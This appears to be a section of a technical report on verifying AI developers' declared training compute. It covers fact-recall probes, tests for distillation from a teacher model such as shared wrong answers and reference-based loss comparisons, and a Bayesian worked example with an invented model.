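Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, did roughly the reverse. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture on the same amount of text, but in one model's text they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept its placeholder within a document and got a new one in the next, so the model could follow a story without learning facts about anyone in it.

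The largest training run used a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. On LAMA, a test of simple facts, the ordinary model scored 33.8% without any supporting text and the anonymised model scored 3.7%. When the researchers supplied the relevant text, the anonymised model scored 45.6% and the ordinary model 38.9%. Given the necessary information, the anonymised model also led by about 5 points on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several implicit steps.

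Recall collapsed partly because Cohen and colleagues also anonymised the test questions. A question about where Dante was born would contain a placeholder instead of his name, so no model could answer it from memory. Their automatic tool missed about 13% of names, so the models may have learned a few facts that the test couldn't detect. They also fine-tuned every model on each test, and none of the tests involved difficult mathematics or code.

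The experiment shows that small models can learn to use supplied information well while knowing very little about named people and places. This is further evidence that recall and reasoning are partly separate, and that a model can have an unusually wide gap between them without learning from a teacher model. We can't tell from the experiment how many facts a large model would lose if its developer used less factual text.

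Developers also choose fact-poor text for ordinary reasons. Lin and colleagues cite Microsoft's Phi models, which trained heavily on synthetic text aimed at reasoning and similar skills and do poorly on factual knowledge. But other models generated that text, so Phi is not a clear example of low recall without a teacher. A model trained mostly on human-written code and mathematics would be a better example. It should recall fewer facts than the size line predicts, and its profile would resemble a distilled student's.

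### Parameters that cost little compute

Some architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models, add storage without adding much computation. In IKP, these models scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models with the same total number of parameters, enough to make them look 1.3 to 1.8 times as large as they are.

A memory table separates storage from computation even further. It holds many entries, but the model reads only a few per token, so the table adds parameters but very little arithmetic. Lin and colleagues mention such designs as a possible way to raise factual capacity without more FLOP. The embedding table in Basareh and colleagues' experiments worked similarly and held most of the invented facts, though those facts were much tidier than real ones.

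Suppose a developer adds a table of 30 billion parameters to a dense model with 30 billion parameters. If the table stores facts as well as ordinary parameters do, the model should recall about as much as a dense model with 60 billion parameters, scoring 52.5% on IKP instead of 47.7%. The table would barely change the training compute, so an inspector who mistook the model for a dense one with 60 billion parameters would overestimate its compute by a factor of two.

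### Pruning and quantisation

Pruning removes parameters from a trained model. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that pruning degraded models' recall of facts from training before it degraded their ability to use information in the prompt. To test the second ability, some prompts contained the answer, some contradicted a fact from training, and others required the model to learn a new pattern from examples.

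A pruned model could therefore seem to know too little for its skills, much like a distilled student. But the study predates today's reasoning models, and learning from a prompt differs from solving a long mathematics problem, so we can't assume that reasoning would survive pruning as well as learning from a prompt does.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that heavy quantisation also reduces recall, and an inspector who tests a model through an API may not know which version is running. Li cites a study in which 11 of 31 hosted versions of Llama models produced outputs inconsistent with Meta's published weights. If the weights are public, the inspector can run them at their original precision. Otherwise, testing the model through several hosts would at least show whether the score depends on the host.

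### Search tools and leaked questions

Search can raise a factual score more than any realistic change in size. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 7.4% to 65.9% when Lin and colleagues supplied the source page, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 90.6% with the same help. A hosted model that looked up its answers without disclosing it could therefore appear to store far more facts than it does.

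The low tier 7 scores in Li's survey are reasonable evidence against a system that searches on every question, but weaker evidence against one that searches selectively. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, an ordinary small model with a search tool used it on only 34% to 41% of questions.

An inspector who has the weights can rule out search by running the model offline. An inspector with only API access could ask about obscure events that happened after the model's training data ended. A model without search should fail almost all of these questions.

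Later models may have trained on the IKP questions. Li recommends keeping the questions private but also announces their release, and Benjamin and Lawrence were able to examine them. Li says his software can produce a new set about different people and places within a few hours. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that had memorised the old answers should score noticeably lower on the new set.

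### Causes, directions and checks

A developer who wanted to mislead an inspector could also lower a model's measured recall, and checks designed to catch honest errors might not detect this.

| Cause | Effect on apparent size | What an inspector might wrongly suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Smaller | Distillation | Ask for a best guess, and rescore with a penalty for wrong answers |
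| Lucky guesses | Slightly larger | Hidden pretraining | Drop half points, and check that scores fall from tier to tier |
| Poor access to stored facts | Smaller | Distillation | Have the model complete the original text |
| Thinking | Usually larger, sometimes smaller | Hidden pretraining or distillation | Test all models in both modes |
| Text that restates rare facts | Larger | A larger model than declared | Use several factual tests with different sources |
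| Text with few facts | Smaller | Distillation | Compare with the base model, and ask what text the developer used |
| Mixture of experts or a memory table | Larger for its compute | Hidden pretraining | Estimate compute from the parameters used per token |
| Pruning or heavy quantisation | Smaller | Distillation | Run the original weights, or compare several hosts |
| Search | Much larger | Hidden pretraining | Run the model offline, or ask about events after its training |
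| Leaked questions | Larger | Hidden pretraining | Write new questions and keep them private |

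## Tests for a teacher: shared wrong answers and other traces

A capability profile can suggest that a model had a teacher, but not which one. Other tests look for traces of a particular teacher, either in the model's mistakes or in the kind of text it has become better at predicting.

### Why shared mistakes are informative

If two models both give the correct year for the founding of Eliot, Maine, they may have been trained on the same Wikipedia page. If both give the same wrong year, a common origin is more likely, because there are hundreds of other wrong years they could have given.

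*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (IKP) uses this idea in a measure called hallucination similarity. Li takes the 400 questions in tiers 5 and 6 and keeps those that both models answered wrongly, leaving out refusals:

hallucination similarity = questions with the same wrong answer / questions both models answered wrongly

Suppose one model gets 90 questions wrong and another gets 60 wrong, including 40 that the first also got wrong. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 14 of those 40, their similarity is 14/40 = 0.35.

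Shared right answers distinguish models less well than shared wrong answers. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from different developers, yet both were right on 56% of the questions that at least one of them answered correctly. For wrong answers, the median similarity between models from different developers is 0.00 and the mean is 0.02, counting only pairs with at least ten questions that both models got wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which probably share weights, gave the same wrong answer to 23 of 41 questions, a similarity of 0.56.

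Li therefore treats a similarity of 0.30 or more as a sign of shared weights, provided the models' correct answers also overlap by at least 60%. A value between 0.10 and 0.30 suggests lineage, meaning that one model was derived from the other, or both from a common ancestor, through further training or distillation. Below 0.10, a pair looks no more alike than two unrelated models.

### Checks on models of known origin

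Li tested the measure on six pairs that he describes as having a publicly known relationship.

| Derived model | Compared with | Shared errors | Same wrong answer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 35 | 4 | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | 164 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Nemotron-70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Nemotron Super 49B | Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 1 | 0.03 |
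| Hermes 3 405B | Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Hermes 3 405B | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* presents these results as confirmation, but three of the four pairs with ten or more shared errors fall below the lineage threshold. Li attributes this to fine-tuning, which can change how a model words its wrong answers. Nemotron-70B and Llama 3.1 70B overlap by 81% in their correct answers, which strongly suggests a common base, but they give matching wrong answers in only one of their 12 shared errors. Low similarity between wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that two models are unrelated, and Li recommends looking at correct and wrong answers together.

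The checks also don't test whether the measure can find a teacher, because none of them compares a student with R1. They pair the Llama student with its base model and the Qwen student with QwQ-32B, which is neither its base nor its teacher. Even a comparison with R1 might not show a match. Worked solutions contain few rare facts, so a student would seldom see R1's mistakes about them and would probably keep many of its base model's mistakes. Hallucination similarity is therefore likely to be better at finding a shared base model than at finding the teacher in trace distillation.

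### Few shared errors and many comparisons

Most of these comparisons use very few questions. Within the model families that Li discusses, pairs have between 7 and 71 shared errors, meaning questions that both models got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had 15 shared errors and never gave the same wrong answer, so Li classifies 4.7 as retrained. But if the true similarity were 0.10, there would still be a 21% chance of no match in 15 questions (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

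Searching many pairs can also turn up high scores by chance. Li compared about 14,000 pairs of models from different developers and lists well over a hundred with a similarity of at least 0.20 and at least ten shared errors. If unrelated models match on 2% of their shared errors, about 1.6% of pairs with ten shared errors would have two or more matches by chance, or roughly 230 out of 14,000. The actual number should be lower, because pairs with more shared errors are less likely to reach 0.20 by chance and pairs with fewer aren't listed. Still, a single high score found in such a search is weak evidence that the two models are related. Li says the same about GPT-5 and Grok 4, which scored 0.38 on 21 shared errors.

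Li puts more weight on patterns across several pairs. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.50 with four models from four developers, which he interprets as a sign that it was trained on text from a mixture of models.

Such patterns can also mislead. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.30 with Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 Max, GPT-4.1 nano and several others. Li suggests that many developers trained on synthetic text from Llama 3.1, but warns that this does not show that any of them distilled it directly. Llama 3.1 also scored 0.31 with GPT-4, which came out more than a year earlier and can't have learned from it. The measure doesn't show which model influenced the other, so text from GPT-4 may have ended up in Llama's training data instead.

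A simpler explanation is also possible, because Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons all depend on a few questions. It refuses most questions it can't answer, and it gave wrong answers to only about 18 of the 400. If several of those have a common wrong answer, Llama will seem related to many models.

Errors in the answer key can make correct answers count as shared mistakes. Before Li corrected it, the key listed 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College, while Wikipedia gives 2017. Two unrelated models that had learned 2017 would have counted as making the same mistake. Li also appears to have used all 400 questions for this test, including ambiguous ones that he excludes from his size estimates. An inspector should therefore read the matching answers as well as count them.

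### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Another approach is to ask which candidate teacher's text the suspect model predicts best. The difficulty is that some text is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, address this by also testing an earlier version of the suspect, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from. They measure how much better the suspect predicts each teacher's text than the earlier version does:

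score for a teacher = earlier version's loss − suspect's loss

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each token, so a lower loss means better prediction. Suppose the loss on teacher A's text falls from 1.00 for the earlier version to 0.90 for the suspect, and the loss on teacher B's text falls from 0.60 to 0.58. A is the more likely teacher because the suspect improved more on A's text (0.10 against 0.02), even though it predicts B's text better.

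To calculate this, an inspector needs the probabilities both models assign to a given text. Anyone can compute them for open-weight models, but many APIs don't provide them.

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 students that improved. On questions the students had not trained on, their method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. Without the student's earlier version to compare against, the method was right for only 2 of the 19, which is worse than guessing. In a separate run with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of the three teachers.

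The method also picked R1 from ten candidates as the teacher of seven released models. DeepSeek had distilled six of them from R1, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on text generated by R1.

These results depend on having a suitable earlier version of the student. For a student built on an instruction-tuned Llama model, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its teacher, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the reference was a version without instruction tuning. The results also depend on seeing the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they failed to identify it as the teacher of any of the seven models. This is a serious limitation because some closed models, including OpenAI's o1, hide their full reasoning.

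Unusual instructions to the teacher can also make it harder to identify. When the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B write in a heavily customised format, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's answers raised the number to three.

### Deciding whether there was a teacher

Choosing the best match among several candidates always produces a name, even if the real teacher isn't among them. Rawat and colleagues therefore also measured the margin between the two highest-scoring candidates and set a minimum for it. Half of their test cases included the true teacher and half didn't, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

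The threshold classified 82.9% of the controlled cases correctly when the student was new but its teacher had appeared in the cases used to set the threshold. When the teacher was new, accuracy fell to 60.5%. For the seven released models, a threshold set on the controlled students classified only 15 of 28 cases correctly. Setting it on the other students of R1 raised the number correct to 26 of 28.

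The margin depends heavily on the teacher. A stricter version of the test also required statistical significance and agreement between two sets of questions. It detected all 12 students of the two reasoning teachers but only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length.

The researchers did not test any model that had no teacher. In every negative case, the model was a distilled student whose teacher they had removed from the list of candidates. An inspector also needs to know how often the method would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that its developer had improved through reinforcement learning alone. Such a model might come to write more like R1 without having trained on R1's text.

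This matters for one of the researchers' own findings. When they compared Alibaba's QwQ-32B with its preview version, R1 was the closest match. QwQ-32B came out two months after R1, so Rawat and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have trained it on R1's output. But Alibaba trained QwQ-32B mainly with reinforcement learning, and the study doesn't show how strong a match that training could produce by itself.

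#### Writing habits

Some teachers leave traces that are easier to see. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered step headings in all 200 sampled answers. A developer can remove a habit like this by changing the instructions.

OpenAI's o1 uses special characters unusually often. To look for this habit in a suspect model, Rawat and colleagues replaced the special characters in o1's text with plain codes and measured how much this lowered the model's score. The score fell by 0.057 to 0.073 for four models they had trained on o1's text, and by at most 0.037 for models they did not expect to have learned from it.

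For DeepSeek-R1 the drop was 0.937, and o1 was also among its closest matches in the main test. This might mean that R1 learned from o1. However, the earlier version in this comparison was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a much smaller and older model. The comparison therefore covers everything that changed between the two models, including the pretraining of V3 on web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. It can't show that DeepSeek deliberately distilled o1. The researchers call these case studies preliminary. (One of them works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.)

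### Calibrating a test with shadow models

Before accusing a developer, an inspector needs to know how often the test flags models that were not trained on the teacher's outputs. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, estimated this by training "shadow models", which simulate the suspect model with and without such training. They fine-tuned 50 copies of Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning written by Qwen2.5-7B, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions.

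They then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on 500 questions. For each question, they calculated whether the suspect's result looked more like those of the distilled shadows or the independent ones. On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model looked more distilled than a randomly chosen independent one only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they added up the evidence from all 500 questions, the two groups did not overlap.

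The test's p-value comes from ranking the suspect among the independent shadows:

p = (1 + independent shadows that score at least as high as the suspect) / (1 + all independent shadows)

With 50 independent shadows, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51 ≈ 0.02. At that significance level, the test flagged every distilled suspect and no independent ones. When Chen and Du paraphrased the teacher's reasoning before training, the evidence weakened, but a smaller version of the test with 20 shadows of each kind still flagged every suspect at a level of 0.05.

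These results are preliminary. They come from a poster for a November 2026 conference and cover one main pairing of teacher and student family. The test also assumes that the inspector has questions the suspect trained on and can reproduce the suspect's training procedure. A teacher's owner might find such questions in its query logs, but an outside inspector usually could not. Training 100 shadows of a large model would also be expensive.

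The independent models learned only from reference answers, and Chen and Du did not test students of a different teacher, so it is unclear whether the test detects this teacher in particular or long reasoning text in general.

### A teacher and hidden compute

Reference-based tests can support the claim that a model learned from R1 rather than from another candidate teacher, which a capability profile cannot do. An inspector could use these tests alongside the profile to check a developer's account of where its model came from.

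But finding a teacher doesn't show how much the student learned from it. In Rawat and colleagues' experiment, 32 answers of at most 2,048 tokens each, or at most about 65,000 tokens in total, left a detectable trace. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, roughly a thirty-millionth of the compute needed to train the same model on 2 trillion tokens. If that little text also leaves a trace in a model of that size, a developer with hidden compute could fine-tune briefly on a teacher's text and then cite the positive result to explain the model's ability.

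A reference-based test also can't detect hidden pretraining from before the earlier version was saved. Both models inherit the effects of that training, so comparing them largely cancels those effects out. Undeclared reinforcement learning after that point could change the scores, but nobody has shown how to use the scores to estimate how much compute it took. Therefore, even correctly identifying the teacher doesn't verify the developer's declared compute.

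## Weighing a capability profile: a worked case

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight dense model with 30 billion parameters and declares 2 trillion training tokens, or 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The model reasons far better than others of its size and release date, and an inspector wants to know why. The model and its scores are invented, but the comparisons use published results.

### What each explanation predicts

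In this table, recall means IKP accuracy relative to other models with 30 billion parameters.

| Explanation | Reasoning | Recall at fixed size | Shared wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods or data | Higher | Normal, or higher if the text is rich in facts | Few with any other model |
| Trace distillation | Much higher | Normal or slightly lower | Some with the base model, probably few with the teacher |
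| Logit distillation | Higher | Slightly higher if used in pretraining, slightly lower in mid-training | Possibly some with the teacher, but untested |
| Larger model than declared | Higher | Higher than the declared size predicts, by 4.8 points per doubling | Few |
| More tokens than declared | Higher | Normal or somewhat higher | Few, except with earlier versions |
| Hidden reinforcement learning | Much higher | Normal, unless refusals or retrieval change | Some with the model it started from |

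Trace distillation and hidden reinforcement learning make almost the same predictions. The last column might separate them if students shared many wrong answers with their teachers, but none of the known pairs in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares a student with its teacher. R1's Llama student gave the same wrong answer as its own base model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 4 of the 35 questions both missed, but it matched the older Llama 3.1 70B on 5 of 16. Matching wrong answers can therefore point to a family of models without identifying the right member.

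An inspector would at least have more errors to compare than with leading models, because models of this size get many hard questions wrong. R1's 32-billion-parameter student and QwQ-32B had 164 shared errors. If unrelated models match on 2% of shared errors and related ones on 10%, we would expect about 3 matches in 164 for an unrelated pair and 16 for a related one. With only 15 shared errors, we would expect 0.3 and 1.5, which are hard to tell apart. But R1's student and QwQ-32B matched on only six of their 164 shared errors, so a low count doesn't rule out a relationship.

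### What counting the parameters rules out

Counting the parameters rules out a larger released model, but the developer may have trained a larger model and then removed some of its parameters.

Recall might not reveal such an ancestor. NVIDIA derived Nemotron Super 49B from Llama 3.3 70B. Nemotron scored 46.1% on IKP, and Llama scored 56.8%. On the size line, Nemotron's score corresponds to about 24 billion parameters, half of what it has. Of the 29 questions both models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer to only one. If a developer left a larger ancestor's training out of its declaration, an inspector who relied on recall and matching wrong answers could easily miss the omission.

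### Three possible recall scores

For a model with 30 billion parameters, the size line predicts a score of 47.7%, with a 90% band from 39.7% to 55.7%. A line fitted only to dense models predicts 46.8%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also lists nine dense models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, which scored between 41.5% and 51.8% and averaged 46.4%.

| Score of the invented model | Equivalent size on the line | Ratio to actual size | Position |
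|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 27 billion | 0.9 | Inside the band |
| 60% | 178 billion | 5.9 | Above the band |
| 35% | 4.8 billion | 0.16 | Below the band |

#### A score of 47%

This is a normal score for the model's size, and most of the explanations predict it. Four of the nine comparison models had quite different training but scored within 4 points of each other:

- QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained mainly with reinforcement learning, scored 47.5%.
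- Qwen 3 32B, which learned from a small set of traces before its reinforcement learning, scored 46.6%.
- Gemma 3 27B, which Google pretrained with logit distillation, scored 46.5%.
- R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek fine-tuned on traces, scored 43.5%.

The model's strong reasoning may also have an innocent explanation, such as better training text or a longer reasoning process before each answer.

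The developer could have used more tokens than declared even though the model's score is normal. The size line doesn't account for training tokens, and 2 trillion is few for a recent model of this size. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 32B on 36 trillion. If fewer tokens mean lower recall, a model trained on only 2 trillion should score somewhat below its peers. The invented model matches them, which is weak evidence of either undeclared tokens or unusually good training text.

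#### A score of 60%

Trace distillation is a poor explanation for this score, since traces usually contain few rare facts. The score is also more extreme than any in the survey, where the largest ratio of apparent to actual size was 5.4. But with about 100 open-weight entries, the true rate of scores this extreme could still be as high as 3%, even if we treat the entries as independent.

Once the inspector has run the model offline to rule out search, the main innocent explanation left is training text that restates rare facts in many forms. Another possibility is leaked test questions, which the developer may not have known about. Undeclared training on fact-rich text would also fit the profile.

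The scores for each tier can help distinguish broad factual knowledge from memorised answers. On average, the nine comparison models scored 73%, 36% and 12% in tiers 3, 4 and 5. Command A, a dense model with 111 billion parameters and an overall score of 61.2%, scored 93%, 77% and 39%. If the invented model has learned as many facts as a larger model, its scores should follow a similar pattern. If it memorised leaked answers, its accuracy should depend little on how obscure the questions are, so its scores in tiers 6 and 7 should also be unusually high. A fresh set of questions would test directly for memorisation.

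Storage capacity sets a loose limit on how many facts a model this small can store. To match a typical model with 178 billion parameters, it would have to store 5.9 times as many bits of facts per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found a limit of 2 bits per parameter, so the small model could do this only if typical models store less than about 0.34 bits. Nobody has measured how much released models store per parameter. The limit also matters less if the developer concentrated on the kinds of facts that IKP tests.

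#### A score of 35%

The shortfall of about 13 points is much too large for distillation to explain. In the best-controlled experiment, distillation lowered recall by less than 2 points before post-training, and the difference mostly disappeared afterwards.

Refusals are a more likely cause, and the inspector can check for them by counting refusals separately from wrong answers. In tier 4, Hermes 3 405B answered 40% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, so it must have declined more than half. Hunyuan-A13B, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, answered 16% correctly and 83% wrongly with extended reasoning. Both models score far below what their sizes predict, but asking for a best guess could raise only Hermes's score much, because Hunyuan declined almost no questions.

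If the invented model rarely refuses, the inspector should look at the training text and at whether the model was compressed. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, 4-bit quantisation reduced storage from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter. If losing stored bits affects recall as much as losing parameters does, this reduction would lower IKP accuracy by about 7 points, over half the shortfall. The inspector can see the precision of the released weights, but not whether the developer compressed the model earlier and then saved it at a higher precision.

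A low score doesn't rule out hidden compute either. The developer could have trained on 20 trillion undeclared tokens of code and mathematics, which would improve reasoning and add few of the facts that IKP tests.

### Why extra tokens are hard to see

Suppose the developer secretly trained the model on 20 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, raising its training compute to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. We can estimate the effect on recall with three assumptions:

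1. Ten times the tokens gives the model ten times as many exposures to each tested fact.
2. Ten times the exposures doubles the number of stored bits, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments when exposures rose from 100 to 1,000.
3. Doubling the stored bits improves recall as much as doubling the number of parameters.

The size line has a slope of 0.159, so the gain is:

0.159 × log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.048

Training on ten times the declared tokens raises expected recall by 4.8 points, from 47.7% to 52.5%, which is well inside the band. If errors around the size line follow a normal distribution, an inspector who flags every model scoring above 55.7% would flag about 5% of correctly declared models and only about 25% of those trained on ten times the declared tokens.

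Even training on the 56 trillion tokens needed to cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP might not produce an unusual recall score. If every tenfold increase in exposures doubled the stored bits, recall would rise by 6.9 points to 54.6%, which is still inside the band.

The second assumption matters most, and the storage experiments support very different values for it.

| Starting point | Effect of ten times the exposures on stored bits | Gain in IKP accuracy |
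|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | Little or none | About 0 points |
| 100 exposures, no junk data | Doubles | 4.8 points |
| 100 exposures, seven parts junk to one part useful text | Rises about 15-fold | 19 points |

The last row comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's junk-data experiment, where more repetition cut the loss in storage from a factor of 20 to 1.3, so storage rose by a factor of 20 / 1.3 ≈ 15. Web text also mixes useful facts with a lot of other material, so the gain from extra tokens could be larger than 4.8 points.

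Longer training is more likely to raise recall when the facts are rare and the model still has free capacity. A fact that appeared 30 times in the declared training might appear 300 times in the longer run, enough for the model to begin learning it. Recall could then rise sharply in the harder tiers. But recall at a given model size has hardly risen among released models, even though developers have probably lengthened training, so a gain near 19 points seems unlikely with typical web text.

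The first assumption could also be wrong in either direction. If the extra tokens are mostly code, they add few exposures to the tested facts, but if they are mostly encyclopedia text, they could add many more than the ratio of tokens suggests.

These uncertainties make it almost impossible to convert a high score into an amount of hidden compute. To reach 60%, the model would have to store 5.9 times as many bits. In the junk-data case, that would take about 9 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the declared number. If each tenfold increase in tokens only doubled the stored bits, it would take roughly 750 trillion, about 370 times the declared number.

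### Updating the odds with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the profile with what the inspector believed beforehand. For distillation and hidden reinforcement learning, it is:

odds after the profile = odds before × (chance of the profile under distillation / chance under hidden reinforcement learning)

If both explanations make the profile equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change.

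The table applies this to the model that reasons far above expectation and recalls 47% of the facts. All starting values and chances are illustrative. The second half of the table adds a positive result from a test for a particular teacher.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of this profile | After the profile | Chance of a positive teacher test | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better methods or data | 50% | 10% | 23% | 10% | 4% |
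| Distillation only | 25% | 40% | 45% | 90% | 74% |
| Hidden reinforcement learning only | 10% | 40% | 18% | 20% | 7% |
| Distillation and hidden reinforcement learning | 5% | 40% | 9% | 90% | 15% |
| More tokens than declared | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1% |

The profile raises the probability of distillation alone from 25% to 45% and that of hidden reinforcement learning alone from 10% to 18%. The odds between them stay at 2.5 to 1, so the profile doesn't favor one over the other. Both probabilities rise because the profile makes better methods a less likely explanation.

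Small differences in recall barely change the odds that a model was distilled. Suppose distilled models score 1.8 points lower on average than models trained with reinforcement learning, with the same spread. A score of 47% would then change those odds by less than 2%, while a score of 35% would multiply them by 2.4. The 2.4 figure depends on both groups' scores following a normal distribution even far from their averages, where refusals and compression probably matter more.

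The positive teacher test raises the odds of distillation alone over hidden reinforcement learning alone to about 11 to 1. With these numbers, the total probability that the model had a teacher is 89%. The total probability of hidden compute changes little, from 25% at the start to 32% after the profile and 22% after the test. Hidden compute remains plausible because the test is just as likely to be positive for a model that had both a teacher and undeclared reinforcement learning as for one that had only a teacher.

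The 20% chance of a false positive for a model trained only with reinforcement learning is a guess, because Rawat and colleagues did not test any model without a teacher. If the true figure were 60%, the odds would rise only from 2.5:1 to 3.75:1.

### The same model behind an API

Now suppose the developer offers the model only through an API and doesn't disclose its size. The three scores give these estimates:

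| Score | Estimated size | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 27 billion | 8.5 to 87 billion |
| 60% | 178 billion | 56 to 570 billion |
| 35% | 4.8 billion | 1.5 to 15 billion |

The inspector can no longer say whether recall is normal for the model's size, because the size estimate comes from recall. If the developer claims 30 billion parameters, a score of 60% conflicts with that claim, because the lower end of the estimated size band is 56 billion. Serious possibilities then include a larger model than declared, fact-rich training text, leaked questions and undisclosed search. If a larger model and fact-rich text make the score equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the score again doesn't change the odds between them.

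Compute is even harder to estimate, because the model may be a mixture of experts. Suppose it scores 60% and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. A dense model with 178 billion parameters would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about six times the declared amount. A mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that used 5.5% of its parameters per token, as DeepSeek V3 does, would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the declared amount. When uncertainty about size is included, the estimate ranges from 3.7 × 10²² to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of almost 200, even if the number of tokens is known.

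The API's speed and price could narrow the range. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* suggests combining its estimates with this approach, called inference economics. The approach is uncertain by at least a factor of two because outsiders don't know what hardware the developer uses or how. Speed depends largely on the parameters used per token, while recall depends more on the total, so a model that recalls as much as a large one but runs as fast as a small one is probably a mixture of experts. Neither measurement shows how many tokens the model was trained on.

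The odds of distillation versus hidden reinforcement learning also don't change for the profile with 47% recall. The teacher test becomes harder because many APIs don't return the probabilities it needs.

### Records and tests that would separate the explanations

The inspector could test reasoning and recall on a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, to see when the reasoning gain appeared. If it grew steadily during pretraining, better data or logit distillation is more likely. A sudden gain after a short period of fine-tuning would suggest traces, while a gain during a long stage of generating and scoring attempts would suggest reinforcement learning. However, the developer chooses which checkpoints to provide and could leave out a stage.

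Training logs of tokens processed and chip hours used would distinguish short training from long training much better than recall can. A chip running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 250,000 hours for the declared training. Training on ten times the tokens would take 2.5 million hours but raise expected recall by only 4.8 points in the central case. The inspector should check that the compute estimated from chip hours agrees with 6ND. To find a separate undeclared run, the inspector would also need records of how the developer's other chips were used, including any that generated attempts for reinforcement learning.

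A random sample of the training text could reveal solutions written by another model, leaked questions or pages that restate rare facts. The inspector could also use it to estimate how often the tested facts appear, which would replace the weakest assumption in the token calculation. A sample that the developer selects would be much less useful. To test a claim that the data is better than ordinary web text, the inspector could train two small models with equal compute, one on the sample and one on web text. If the model trained on the sample doesn't reason better, the claim becomes less convincing, although some benefits may appear only in larger models.

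If the developer says that it distilled the model, it should name the teacher and provide the teacher's text, along with the checkpoint from just before distillation. Trace distillation takes little compute, so the inspector could repeat the fine-tuning on that checkpoint and compare the result with the released model. If the repeated run reaches the same reasoning scores, the traces are enough to explain the gain from that checkpoint onward. If it falls well short, the developer has left something out, and hidden reinforcement learning becomes more likely. Neither result would verify the compute used before the checkpoint, so the inspector would still need the pretraining logs.
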